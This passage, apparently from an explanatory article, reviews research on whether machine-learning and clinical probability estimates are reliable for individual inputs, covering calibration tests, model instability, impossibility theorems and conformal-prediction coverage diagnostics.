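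The main real example is a neural network that predicts atomization energies, the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. Its developers had recalibrated its uncertainties on data held out of training. Pernot examined 13,885 test molecules from QM9, a standard chemistry dataset. Z² averaged 0.96 across all of them, close to the ideal value of 1. He then sorted the molecules in three separate ways, by stated uncertainty, by mass and by the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, and divided each ordering into 100 bins of about 139 molecules. For each bin he calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average of Z² and checked whether it contained 1. With a perfect estimator, about 95% of the intervals should contain 1.

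When Pernot sorted by stated uncertainty, 86% of the bins passed. This is below the target, but the failing bins showed no pattern, and intervals from bins of this size can be somewhat too narrow. Pernot considers the consistency acceptable. The share fell to 60% when he sorted by mass and 62% when he sorted by atomic composition. Most of the failing mass bins contained molecules lighter than 120 daltons. Z² averaged around 0.5 there, which means the stated standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large.

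A chemist would therefore distrust many good predictions for light molecules, which wastes effort but is usually safer than trusting bad ones. For molecules heavier than the main group, the uncertainties were slightly too small. The usual plot of errors against stated uncertainty would not have shown either problem. Sorting the molecules by mass revealed both because mass happened to be relevant, but each result is still an average over more than a hundred molecules.

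### The same patient in a different model

Medical researchers have studied a different source of error, the set of patients used to build a model. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression to predict these deaths, using eight predictors such as age and blood pressure. They included a lasso penalty, which shrinks the predictors' weights to limit overfitting. They then fitted the same kind of model to a random subset of 500 patients, 35 of whom had died.

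They used the bootstrap to see how much the predictions depended on the sample. They drew 500 at random from the 500 patients, allowing repeats, and built a new model from scratch. They repeated this many times and compared the risks the models gave each patient. They did the same with the full dataset.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
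| Range across refits for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| Difference between refits and original, average patient | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Difference between refits and original, worst patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

The c-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the share of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. The model fitted to 500 patients scored slightly better than the one fitted to the full dataset, and 95% of its refits scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on the original 500 patients. The c-statistic combines a very large number of pairs, so individual risks can change a lot without affecting it much. A reader who saw only these scores would have little reason to suspect such changes.

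The small-sample models did not look good on every average, however. Their calibration curves, which plot observed against predicted risk, varied widely from refit to refit, so checking calibration would have exposed a problem that the c-statistic did not. The range of 0 to 0.8 is also an extreme case. The typical patient's risk changed by about two percentage points, which is still fairly large given that only 7% of the patients died.

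Disagreement between refits is evidence of error at an individual input, but it doesn't measure the error directly. If two models give the same patient risks of 0.1 and 0.7, at least one is wrong by 0.3 or more, but nobody can tell which. More generally, suppose that the modelling procedure is repeated on many samples. For a patient with true risk p,

mean squared error = (average prediction − p)² + variance of the predictions.

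The spread shows only the second term. A model that ignored all eight predictors and gave every patient the overall death rate would be very stable but wrong for most of them. The refits also share any flaw in the original data, such as a missing predictor or an unrepresentative hospital. For related reasons, *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) avoids calling these ranges confidence intervals, a term that would suggest the true risk is probably inside them.

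Riley and Collins also ran a simulation in which they knew each person's true risk. The risk depended on one predictor, and ten others were noise. For each of several sample sizes, they generated 1,000 training sets, fitted a model to each and applied all the models to the same 100,000 people. With 100 people in the training set, predictions for a person with a true risk of about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. This spread does show error, because the predictions can be compared with the true risk.

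The simulation also shows that individual predictions need much more data than averages do. The minimum sample under the researchers' criteria was 385 people, enough to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. At that size, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but the individual predictions varied greatly. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6.

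More flexible methods don't necessarily help. Riley and Collins trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 752 of the heart-attack patients with the software's default settings. Across the refits, patients with an original estimated risk of 0.1 received estimates from 0 to 0.5, and those at 0.6 or above received estimates from roughly 0 to 1. Limiting the depth of the trees cut the average difference from 0.047 to 0.019, the same as for a lasso model on the same patients.

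### Six estimators with known probabilities

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six estimators on synthetic data with known p(x). Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified training loss, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout. The others were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the joint distribution of inputs and classes. Each input was a point on a plane, and the probability of each class depended only on the point's distance from the centre. The two main datasets, A and B, differed in how these probabilities changed with distance. Training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points.

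All six recovered the true probabilities reasonably well where most of the data lay, and they improved with more training data. Results were worse in the outer part of the distribution, beyond a distance of 30 in dataset A and 20 in dataset B, where about 6% of each dataset's points should fall according to the formulas that generated them. In this region, the neural networks' estimates were first too low and then too high in dataset A, but almost exactly right in dataset B. The Gaussian process and the mixture model gave probabilities too close to 0.5 in both datasets. The researchers note that scores over the whole test set don't necessarily reveal these errors, because they affect so few points.

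They also tested the estimators much farther out, at distances of around 100 and then 700 to 1,000. Most of the neural networks gave one class a probability of almost 1, with almost no stated uncertainty. This happens because networks with the common ReLU activation function are made of linear pieces, so far enough from the training data, their raw scores change linearly with distance. The gap between the scores keeps growing, and the softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function helped only sometimes.

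In these two datasets, the networks' near-certainty was close to the truth, because one class has a much longer tail and accounts for nearly all points at great distances. The Gaussian process's prediction of about 0.5 was more cautious but less accurate. The result therefore counts less against the networks than it first appears to, although they had no training data from which to learn that one class dominates at those distances.

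Another test shows that these estimators can't be relied on to extrapolate correctly. The researchers drew both classes from the same distribution, so the true probability of each was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from both ensembles and from dropout varied greatly with the training settings and even with the direction from the centre. The evidential network could give the correct 0.5, but it reported an uncertainty near zero, which should require plenty of evidence. The Gaussian process also stayed near 0.5, but its uncertainty shrank almost to zero everywhere as the training set grew. Only the mixture model gave the right probability with high uncertainty.

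Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from three simple datasets. A camera image has far more than two dimensions, and its relevant features are much harder to identify. Still, even with an unusually easy problem and thousands of examples, these estimators' good results on familiar inputs did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Recalibration can make individual estimates worse

Engineers often recalibrate a model that has a poor calibration score, but this can make its predictions for individual inputs less stable. Riley and Collins tried this with the random forest of limited depth, using 452 of the 752 patients to build the forest and the other 300 to recalibrate it. The average difference between refits and the original model rose from 0.019 to 0.045. Most of the increase came from having fewer patients to build the forest, but the 300 patients were also too few to estimate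 the correction precisely.

Recalibration can also fit familiar data too closely. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports tests of two recalibration methods on three tasks. An ensemble made by varying the parameters of one trained model gave uncertainties that behaved much like those of separately trained networks. On inputs unlike the training data, the original uncertainties reflected the true uncertainty better than the recalibrated ones. Recalibration on familiar data could therefore make the estimates worse where a user most needs a warning. The effect was subtle, and the predictions alone were not enough to explain it.

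*JUCAL* (2026) describes an extreme form of recalibration that brings a classifier's ECE to zero and keeps its accuracy, but leaves it as uninformative about individual inputs as a model that always outputs the base rate.

### When the errors change a decision

A wrong probability does no harm if the right one would have led to the same action. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) analyses how much grouping loss worsens decisions based on a calibrated probability. The effect depends on how the true probabilities are spread around the calibrated probability, and on how close the calibrated probability is to the decision threshold.

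A user might act whenever a classifier with a grouping loss of 0.06 gives a probability above 0.5. If the calibrated probability is 0.7, the true probabilities could be 0.5 for 60% of the inputs and 1 for the rest. Acting is never the worse choice for these inputs, so the errors in the probabilities don't lead to worse decisions. If the calibrated probability is 0.5, however, the true probabilities could be about 0.26 for half of the inputs and 0.74 for the other half. A user who knew them would guess wrong 26% of the time, while one who sees only 0.5 would guess wrong half the time.

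When the threshold is low, a much smaller variance among the true probabilities guarantees that some inputs are above it. If inputs share a calibrated probability c below a threshold t, and none has a true probability above t, the variance of their true probabilities can't exceed c(t − c). In the braking example, c is 0.004 and t is 0.05, so the limit is about 0.0002. The low-sun frames raised the actual variance to about 0.0009, so some frames had to be above the threshold. Both variances are smaller than the noise in the ImageNet estimates, so a grouping loss too small to detect with that method can still be large enough to hide a failure to brake.

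The medical studies come closest to measuring changed decisions. With a treatment threshold of 0.1, Riley, Pate and colleagues estimated that some patients with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in a model built from another 500 patients. With the full dataset, the chance was small except for patients very close to the threshold. These figures count disagreements between models, so they don't show which classification was right or whether treatment would have helped.

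Unstable predictions can also be harmless, and a model that makes them can still be useful. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.1, a patient gets the same treatment whether the prediction is 0.3 or 0.9. Net benefit weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones. Riley and Collins found that it was positive in every refit at thresholds up to 0.2, even for models developed from 300 patients. At thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, it was positive in some refits and negative in others. Prescribing statins to people with a predicted risk of heart disease above 10% may also reduce disease in the population even if the model selects some of the wrong people.

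These studies show that an estimator with good average scores can still make large errors on individual inputs. None of them tracked what doctors, drivers or automatic controllers did with the estimates, so we can't tell from them how often those errors lead to harmful decisions in practice.

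## Can reliability on an individual input be verified from data?

Good averages can hide large errors at particular inputs, but inputs are hard to check one at a time because an exact input rarely occurs twice. Suppose p(x), the probability that a scene contains a pedestrian given its camera frame, is 0.30 for a washed-out frame. Engineers would need more than 300 scenes with exactly the same pixels to estimate p(x) to within 0.05, and they normally have one. If that scene contains a pedestrian, p(x) can't be zero, but it could be almost any other value.

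*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives an example in which the input is a date and the outcome is whether it rains. In one world, the probability of rain is 0.5 every day. In another, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right every day in the first world and off by 0.5 every day in the second. But each date occurs only once, so nobody can tell the two worlds apart from weather records, however long the records are.

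### From the average to the individual

There are intermediate levels between calibration on average and calibration at every input. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, define four levels for numerical outcomes. Each requires the outcomes to match the stated quantiles, but over different sets of cases:

| Level | Where outcomes must match the stated quantiles | Can a deterministic forecaster guarantee it? |
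|---|---|---|
| Average calibration | Over all cases together | Yes |
| Group calibration | Within each group on a list chosen in advance | Yes |
| Adversarial group calibration | Within every group of inputs above a minimum size | No |
| Individual calibration | At every input | No |

A deterministic forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input, as most models do.

The groups used to check calibration have to be defined by the inputs, not the outcomes. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because anyone could form a group from the cases a predictor got wrong. Even correct probabilities fail that standard. For example, a forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin is miscalibrated on the tosses that landed heads. But when each input occurs only once, it is hard to tell whether a group's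 outcomes differ from its forecasts because the forecasts were bad or just by chance.

Medical statisticians use a similar series of increasingly strict standards. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall rate of the disease. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are not too extreme or too moderate overall. Moderate calibration is calibration in the usual sense. They cite a suggestion that checking it precisely takes at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues call this "a utopic goal" and advise against aiming for it.

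### Why no test can certify a forecaster

Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite dataset can certify individual calibration for a deterministic forecaster. They measure the error at an input by how far the outcomes' positions among the stated quantiles depart from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Suppose that a test passes a forecaster with some probability in one world. Then there is another world where the test passes the same forecaster at least as often, although its error is 0.25 or more at every input. The proof resembles the rain example:

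1. For each input, draw one outcome from its true distribution and freeze it, so that this input always has this outcome. The result is a frozen world, and different draws give different frozen worlds.
2. No input appears twice in the data, so nobody can see that an outcome is frozen. Data from a randomly chosen frozen world therefore have the same distribution as data from the original world.
3. The test's pass rate in the original world is thus the average of its pass rates in the frozen worlds. At least one frozen world must have a pass rate as high as this average.
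4. In that world, the outcome at x always falls at the same quantile c of the forecast. The error is c²/2 + (1 − c)²/2, which is never less than 0.25.

No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would serve as a test. Adversarial group calibration also cannot be guaranteed, for the same reason. In a frozen world, where each input has a fixed outcome, that outcome is always in the same half of its forecast distribution, upper or lower. One of these two groups of inputs must contain at least half of all cases, and the forecasts are miscalibrated on that group.

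The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that no single input has positive probability. The second assumption is strictly false for a digital camera, which can produce only finitely many images, but repeats are so rare that this hardly matters. However, a medical model with three yes-or-no predictors has only eight possible inputs, so a large hospital could check its reliability on each one. The proof also would not apply if several labels were collected for the same input.

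The problem doesn't require completely frozen outcomes, so it remains even though an engineer might object that the frozen worlds are contrived and that nobody could have forecast better in them from the same data. In the braking example, the data would look the same whether the true probability was 0.004 in all 10,000 frames, or 0.30 in a random 1% of them and about 0.001 in the rest. The car should brake in that 1%, but testers can find those frames only if they share a feature, such as low sun.

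Reporting a range for p(x) instead of a single number doesn't avoid the problem. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) cites a proof by Barber that such a range can't be made arbitrarily narrow without assumptions, even for yes-or-no outcomes. This is because p(x) in a frozen world is 0 or 1, the same as the outcome, so a range that contains p(x) 90% of the time in every world must also contain the outcome 90% of the time. If p(x) is 0.30 everywhere, at least two-thirds of the ranges must run from 0 to 1. If p(x) is 0.004 everywhere, this argument allows a narrow range next to zero, because the outcome is nearly always 0.

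For numerical outcomes, Medarametla and Candès prove that an interval guaranteed to contain the median outcome for an input x with 90% probability must also contain the actual outcome with at least 90% probability. More data therefore can't shrink the interval below the width needed to contain the outcome that often.

### The price of coverage in every subgroup

Prediction sets make a weaker claim, but they can still fail badly for some kinds of input even when marginal coverage, the share of all cases in which the set contains the outcome, is high. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

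Conditional coverage would rule this out, but Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014 that any method guaranteeing it for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring. One such method ignores the data and returns all possible values 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, which gives every patient exactly 90% coverage but no information.

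Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage meet it. They miss at most 1% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be only 10%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees a miss rate of at most α in every subgroup of size δ or more. Their main theorem shows that, when no single input has positive probability, no method that meets the requirement can produce substantially narrower intervals on average.

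The cost depends on the errors. Suppose a system's errors in estimating the distance to an obstacle follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The simple method then needs these widths to keep 90% coverage in every subgroup above a given size:

| Smallest protected subgroup | Marginal coverage needed | Interval width | Minimum held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average only) | 90% | 6.6 m | 9 |
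| 10% of cases | 99% | 10.3 m | 99 |
| 1% of cases | 99.9% | 13.2 m | 999 |
| 0.1% of cases | 99.99% | 15.6 m | 9,999 |

The last column is the smallest number of held-out cases with which split conformal prediction, the standard version of the method, gives a finite interval. These widths might be tolerable for some uses, but real errors often have heavier tails. If one estimate in 50 is off by 40 metres or more, a 90% interval can leave out those errors, while a 99% interval has to extend to at least 40 metres. The intervals also get wider in clear weather, because the method has no information about which subgroup needs wider ones. Guaranteeing coverage only for a limited list of subgroups can widen the intervals much less.

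### Does a single case have a correct probability?

These theorems assume that p(x) exists but is hidden. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that a single case has a correct probability at all. Roth and colleagues illustrate this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, with a life insurer who wants the probability that a particular woman will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate among 65-year-old women with high blood pressure, but could also take account of her weight, job or vaccinations, and each choice gives a different rate. If the insurer uses everything known about her, she is the only person in the group.

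Hu traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Both were frequentists, who identify probabilities with frequencies, and according to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) they raised it as an objection to probabilities for single cases. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* reports that Reichenbach advised preferring the more specific of the classes with suitable statistics. The rate in a more specific class is more relevant to the individual case, but it is less certain because the class has fewer members.

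Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) goes further and questions whether the probability p(x) has one true value even when everyone agrees on the input x, because the probability also depends on choices such as the time period. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends the argument to the seemingly objective odds of casino roulette. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better by using more information. *Reviving Frequentism* defends the opposite view, that the fundamental laws of physics determine the right reference class, though people may be unable to identify it. Roth and colleagues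 take no side and allow that every true probability might be 0 or 1.

Engineers can avoid part of this dispute by fixing the input and the operating conditions, which gives p(x) its meaning in the braking example. But they still have to choose what information the input includes. The medical model with eight possible inputs could pass a complete check and still give a patient very little information, because its inputs leave out almost everything about them.

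Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on modelling choices that usually go unreported. They built models in 594 ways to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the type of model, the definitions of some measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training data. They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.04 on average when only the sample varied and 0.39 when everything varied, with a span of 0.99 for one patient. At a treatment threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to treat a patient, only slightly less than the 12% with 400 training patients. The models nevertheless ranked patients very well on average.

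Every model used the same six predictors, so most of this variation isn't the classic reference class problem. Adding or removing predictors would probably have increased the variation.

Höltgen argues that probabilities don't need to be correct for single cases to be useful. If the predicted number of events matches the actual number in each set of cases with the same stakes, the predictions give the correct total benefit or harm of a policy. That is true, but it's a weak standard for safety. The classifier in the braking example meets it, since it predicts 40 pedestrians in the 10,000 frames and there are 40. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the classifier also correctly predicts that never braking does as much harm as 760 needless stops. Braking in the low-sun frames would reduce that harm to the equivalent of 260 needless stops, but no one could tell this from the classifier's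 output.

### Assuming that similar inputs behave alike

The most common way around the impossibility results is to assume that p(x) changes gradually. If patients who differ slightly have nearly the same risk, a doctor can estimate one patient's risk from the outcomes of similar patients. Given a limit on how fast the risk can change, the doctor can also calculate a margin of error for the estimate.

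Finding enough similar patients is difficult. If a model has eight predictors and patients count as similar when they fall in the same tenth of each predictor's range, there are 100 million combinations. Having 300 patients in each combination would take 30 billion patients. Real patients cluster in far fewer combinations, which helps with common types of patient but not with rare ones. Barber and colleagues note that the methods in this tradition achieve conditional coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

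Data can't confirm the assumption that similar inputs have similar risks. Any test that accepts data from a world where this holds would also accept data from some world where each input's outcome is already fixed, so that its risk is either 0 or 1. The assumption has to come from other knowledge, such as physiology or optics. It's plausible that a blood pressure one point higher barely changes a patient's risk, but less plausible that a small change in the angle of the sun always has a small effect on a camera image. A patient can therefore be told only that the estimate is about right if people with similar measurements also have similar risks.

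### Randomised forecasts

Zhao and colleagues found that individual calibration becomes possible if the forecaster is randomised. Suppose a drug always lowers a certain patient's blood pressure by 12 points. A deterministic forecaster that predicts a median of 10 is too low every time. A randomised forecaster might state a median of 8 on some occasions and 15 on others, so that the true value is above the stated median half of the time. The other quantiles must also match their stated rates, so the true value must fall below the stated 90% quantile 90% of the time.

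This can be tested with one outcome per input because the randomness comes from the forecaster. The tester draws a random number r between 0 and 1, gives it to the forecaster with the input, and checks whether the outcome falls near quantile r of the resulting forecast. With 1,000 test cases, the tester can measure the failure rate to within about four percentage points. The resulting guarantee is fairly loose. If the outcome's quantile level is more than 0.05 from r in 2% of cases, the individual error could still exceed 0.15 at up to 19% of inputs.

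A forecaster can achieve this kind of individual calibration almost perfectly by giving a very wide distribution centred on a random point, but such a forecast isn't useful. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to be both calibrated and precise. When they predicted crime rates in US communities, putting more weight on individual calibration almost always improved calibration in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data, but made the forecasts less precise. Ordinary recalibration improved average calibration but had little effect on the worst group. The method is most useful when the input almost determines the outcome and the model hasn't learned the relationship. If the outcome is noisy, the forecasts have to be very wide.

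Randomisation is most valuable when someone could exploit a predictable mistake. In a simulation, a bank approved customers based on forecasts of their creditworthiness. When customers applied at random, the bank earned less with randomised, individually calibrated forecasts than with ordinary ones. But the randomised forecasts did much better than the ordinary ones when customers had learned who was likely to be approved by mistake.

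A patient gains much less from this. They receive one random draw, and a second request might produce a noticeably different answer. Averaging the draws would remove this variation, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The patient knows only that errors for people with their measurements don't systematically go in one direction, and the forecast they received may still be far off. The method also doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road.

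### Insurance against wrong forecasts

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, propose compensating people for wrong forecasts. In their example, a patient gains $10 from a product if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so the patient expects to gain $4 on average. The patient then makes a bet with the forecaster, paying $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it fails. The bet is fair by the forecaster's probability. The patient now gains $4 either way, even if the 50% is wrong.

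In general, the patient bets the difference between the losses under the two outcomes, which the patient knows without knowing the true probability. The forecaster may also state a margin of error around the probability, which makes the bet slightly more favourable to it. If the true chance in the example is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average, but it bets with many people and only has to break even overall. Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts after each gain or loss, and prove that the average loss shrinks to zero even if some people bet only to exploit the forecaster's mistakes.

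They tested the idea with a simulated airline and real records of flight delays from 2015. Passengers worried about a delay could buy insurance at a price based on the airline's forecast. This made more of the cautious passengers willing to fly, which raised the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. The passengers' preferences were invented, so we can infer little about real airlines from the size of the gain.

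This could be a good solution for a passenger, since money can make up for many delays. But the paper's title somewhat overstates the result, because the insurance doesn't make the decision right. At a true chance of 10%, the product costs its user $0.80 on average, so the patient shouldn't use it. With the bet, the patient uses it anyway and the forecaster pays. No payment can restore a patient's health after a missed tumour, and a pedestrian never agreed to the bet.

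### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible data distribution, but they don't show that estimates for individual inputs are bad. A forecaster could be right at every input even though no dataset could prove it. In simulations with known probabilities, most estimators come reasonably close to the true values where training data are plentiful.

Data can also show that a forecaster is wrong, for example by revealing a large calibration error. Roth and colleagues show that disagreement between two models gives a more targeted test. If the models' predicted risks differ by at least 0.1 for 20% of patients, then one model gives the higher risk for at least half of those patients. In that group, the two average predictions are at least 0.1 apart. The observed rate can't match both, so at least one model's average is off by 0.05 or more. Correcting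 that model's predictions for the group makes it more accurate, and repeating the process leads the models to agree on almost every patient.

Roth and colleagues require both sides to agree on the data. Their result need not conflict with Barreñada and colleagues, who suggest that doctors may have to accept equally useful models that give the same patient very different risks, because many of the ovarian cancer models came from different hospitals or used different definitions. Where the data are shared, a large disagreement is a reason to improve the models.

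Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, and they will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest giving those cases to a panel of experts, which is feasible because there are few such cases.

Very low probabilities are easier to check than the theorems might suggest. Since the true probabilities of the 10,000 braking frames average 0.004, at most 8% of the frames can have a probability above the threshold of 0.05, whether or not p(x) changes gradually. If the average were 0.00001, at most 0.02% could. To show with 95% confidence that the average is that low, engineers would need about 300,000 independent test frames with no pedestrian in the car's path, and they still wouldn't know which frames were above the threshold.

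## What can be tested or guaranteed between the average and the individual?

No test on data alone can certify an estimator at every input. Engineers can still check it on small parts of the input space, which they choose themselves or find with an algorithm. They can also build estimators with guarantees that hold for many groups of inputs at once.

Most of these tests are for prediction sets, which either contain the outcome or miss it in each test case. They also work for a classifier that gives a single label. A label with 99% confidence amounts to a one-member set with a target coverage of 0.99, and the set misses the outcome whenever the label is wrong.

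### Groups, clusters and slabs

The simplest check is to split the test cases into groups and measure coverage in each. Let C_g be the share of cases in group g whose set contains the outcome, and let 1 − α be the target coverage. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, review several ways to turn these shares into one number. A common one is the coverage gap, the average distance from the target over the G groups:

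CovGap = (1/G) × Σ |C_g − (1 − α)|.

A weighted version replaces 1/G with each group's share of the test cases, so large groups count for more. Another option is to report only the lowest C_g.

The weights matter a lot for rare conditions. Suppose one of ten groups is low-sun scenes, which make up one scene in a thousand, and coverage there is 0.50 against a target of 0.99. If the other nine groups are on target, the coverage gap is 0.049, but the weighted gap is only 0.0005.

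With few cases per group, both versions report gaps that aren't real, just as ECE does with very narrow bins.

When nobody knows which groups matter, researchers often use k-means, an algorithm that gathers nearby inputs into clusters. But k-means ignores coverage, so a cluster can mix inputs whose prediction sets are too small with inputs whose sets are too large, and the two errors cancel. Grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets doesn't help if all the sets are the same size. Grouping them by outcome is misleading, because even a perfect 90% interval misses the most extreme outcomes, and a group made up of those will have coverage near zero.

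Worst-case slab coverage searches for a bad region instead of fixing the regions in advance. A slab is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum of the features, v·x, lies between two limits a and b. The computer tries many directions v and many limits, and reports

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) is the lowest coverage in any slab {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b} that contains at least a fraction δ of the test cases.

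Searching slabs of the input space for the lowest coverage can find a failure that depends on one feature, such as the height of the sun, or on a simple combination of features. However, the lowest of thousands of noisy averages will be low even if nothing is wrong. Braun and colleagues searched 1,000 slabs in simulated cases where the chance of a miss did not depend on the input, and the worst coverage they reported fell further below the target as they added features.

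They also compared the metrics on synthetic data with eight features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The outcome's standard deviation rose from 0.5 in the middle of that feature's range to 2.5 at either end. They tested two kinds of 90% interval on 1,500 cases. Fixed-width intervals contained nearly every outcome in the middle but only about two-thirds at the ends. Exact intervals, built from the true distribution, had 90% coverage everywhere.

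| Metric | Fixed-width intervals | Exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-case slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Excess-risk test | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The cluster metrics barely separate the bad intervals from the perfect ones. The rule the researchers describe for choosing the number of clusters would give about six clusters of 250 cases, and chance alone would then produce a gap of about 0.015. Slab coverage detected the bad intervals, but it also flagged the perfect ones as faulty. Its estimates for the perfect intervals were still too pessimistic with 50,000 test cases.

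### Predicting which cases the sets will miss

The last row of the table is Braun and colleagues' own test, which they call the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). It works as follows:

1. For each test case, record Z = 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and Z = 0 if it misses.
2. Split the test cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict Z from the input x, and use it to predict coverage, h(x), for the cases in the fifth.
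3. Repeat this for each part, so that every case gets a prediction from a classifier that never saw it in training.
4. Score these predictions with a proper scoring rule. Then score the constant prediction 1 − α on the same cases, and subtract the classifier's average loss from the constant's.

If coverage is 1 − α at every input, x does not help predict a miss, so no classifier can have a lower expected loss than the constant one. If a classifier beats the constant one by more than chance would allow, coverage must vary with the input.

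The size of the difference also has a meaning. Let r(x) be the true coverage at x. With the Brier score, the expected difference is

mean (r(x) − (1 − α))² − mean (h(x) − r(x))².

The first term is what the test is meant to measure, the squared distance between true coverage and the target. The second is the classifier's error, which can only lower the result, so the test gives a lower bound on the true deviation, apart from chance variation in the test data.

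Braun and colleagues recommend a different score, L1, which only requires the classifier to predict whether coverage at x is above or below the target. Each case predicted below adds (1 − α) − Z to the total, and each case predicted above adds Z − (1 − α). If every prediction is correct, the average is the mean distance between r(x) and the target. Wrong predictions lower it. For example, suppose coverage is 0.85 for half the inputs and 0.95 for the rest, with a target of 0.90. A perfect classifier would give 0.05, one that is right 80% of the time would give 0.03, and one that guesses at random would give 0. In the synthetic experiment, the true mean distance was 0.098 and the test's estimate was 0.091.

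A result near zero can mean that coverage is right everywhere or that the classifier failed to learn where coverage is wrong, and in general there is no way to tell which. In a frozen world like those in the impossibility proof, coverage would be 0 or 1 at every input. Its mean distance from a 90% target would be 0.18, and no classifier could detect any of it. Results can also be negative. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the logarithmic-score version of the test gave −0.22 for one type of prediction set. The L1 version found a mean distance of about 0.15 for the same sets, so the negative result was only a sign that the classifier's probabilities were poor.

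The choice of classifier therefore matters. Braun and colleagues compared several on eight regression datasets, expressing each result as a percentage of the largest deviation any classifier found on that dataset. For the L1 score, the best classifier averaged 73%, LightGBM (a fast method that combines many decision trees) averaged 69%, and predicting coverage from k-means clusters averaged 34%. For the Brier score, the figures were 54% for the best classifier and 11% for k-means clusters.

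In a harder synthetic test, the noise tripled inside ten narrow bands of one feature. With 3,000 test cases, LightGBM located the bands, but the clusters missed them. However, the bands together contained a fifth of all cases, or about 60 each.

### Comparing conformal methods

Braun and colleagues also used the test to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 datasets, with a target of 90%. All of them have the same marginal guarantee, so the usual score can't separate them. Six of the datasets have a single numerical outcome, and averaging the published results over those six gives these figures for some of the methods:

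| Method | Mean distance from 90% coverage (at least) | Average size, relative to fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 0.072 | 1.00 |
| Smallest possible volume | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| Predicted upper and lower quantiles | 0.054 | 0.97 |
| Outcomes with the highest predicted density | 0.044 | 0.90 |
| Threshold adjusted by sampling from a learned distribution (C-PCP) | 0.037 | 1.29 |
| Width proportional to the predicted standard deviation | 0.028 | 0.99 |

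The researchers conclude that better conditional coverage often comes with larger sets, as it did with C-PCP. But scaling the interval width by a predicted standard deviation improved conditional coverage more, with almost no increase in set size. A developer predicting a single numerical outcome should probably try that first.

The results were less clear for the six datasets with several outcomes. On two of these, C-PCP had the largest average deviation, more than 0.11, and its results varied greatly between runs. On two others, which involve predicting eight quantities, even the best method had an average deviation of at least 0.06. These figures are lower bounds, so a method could rank well because its failures are hard for the classifier to learn.

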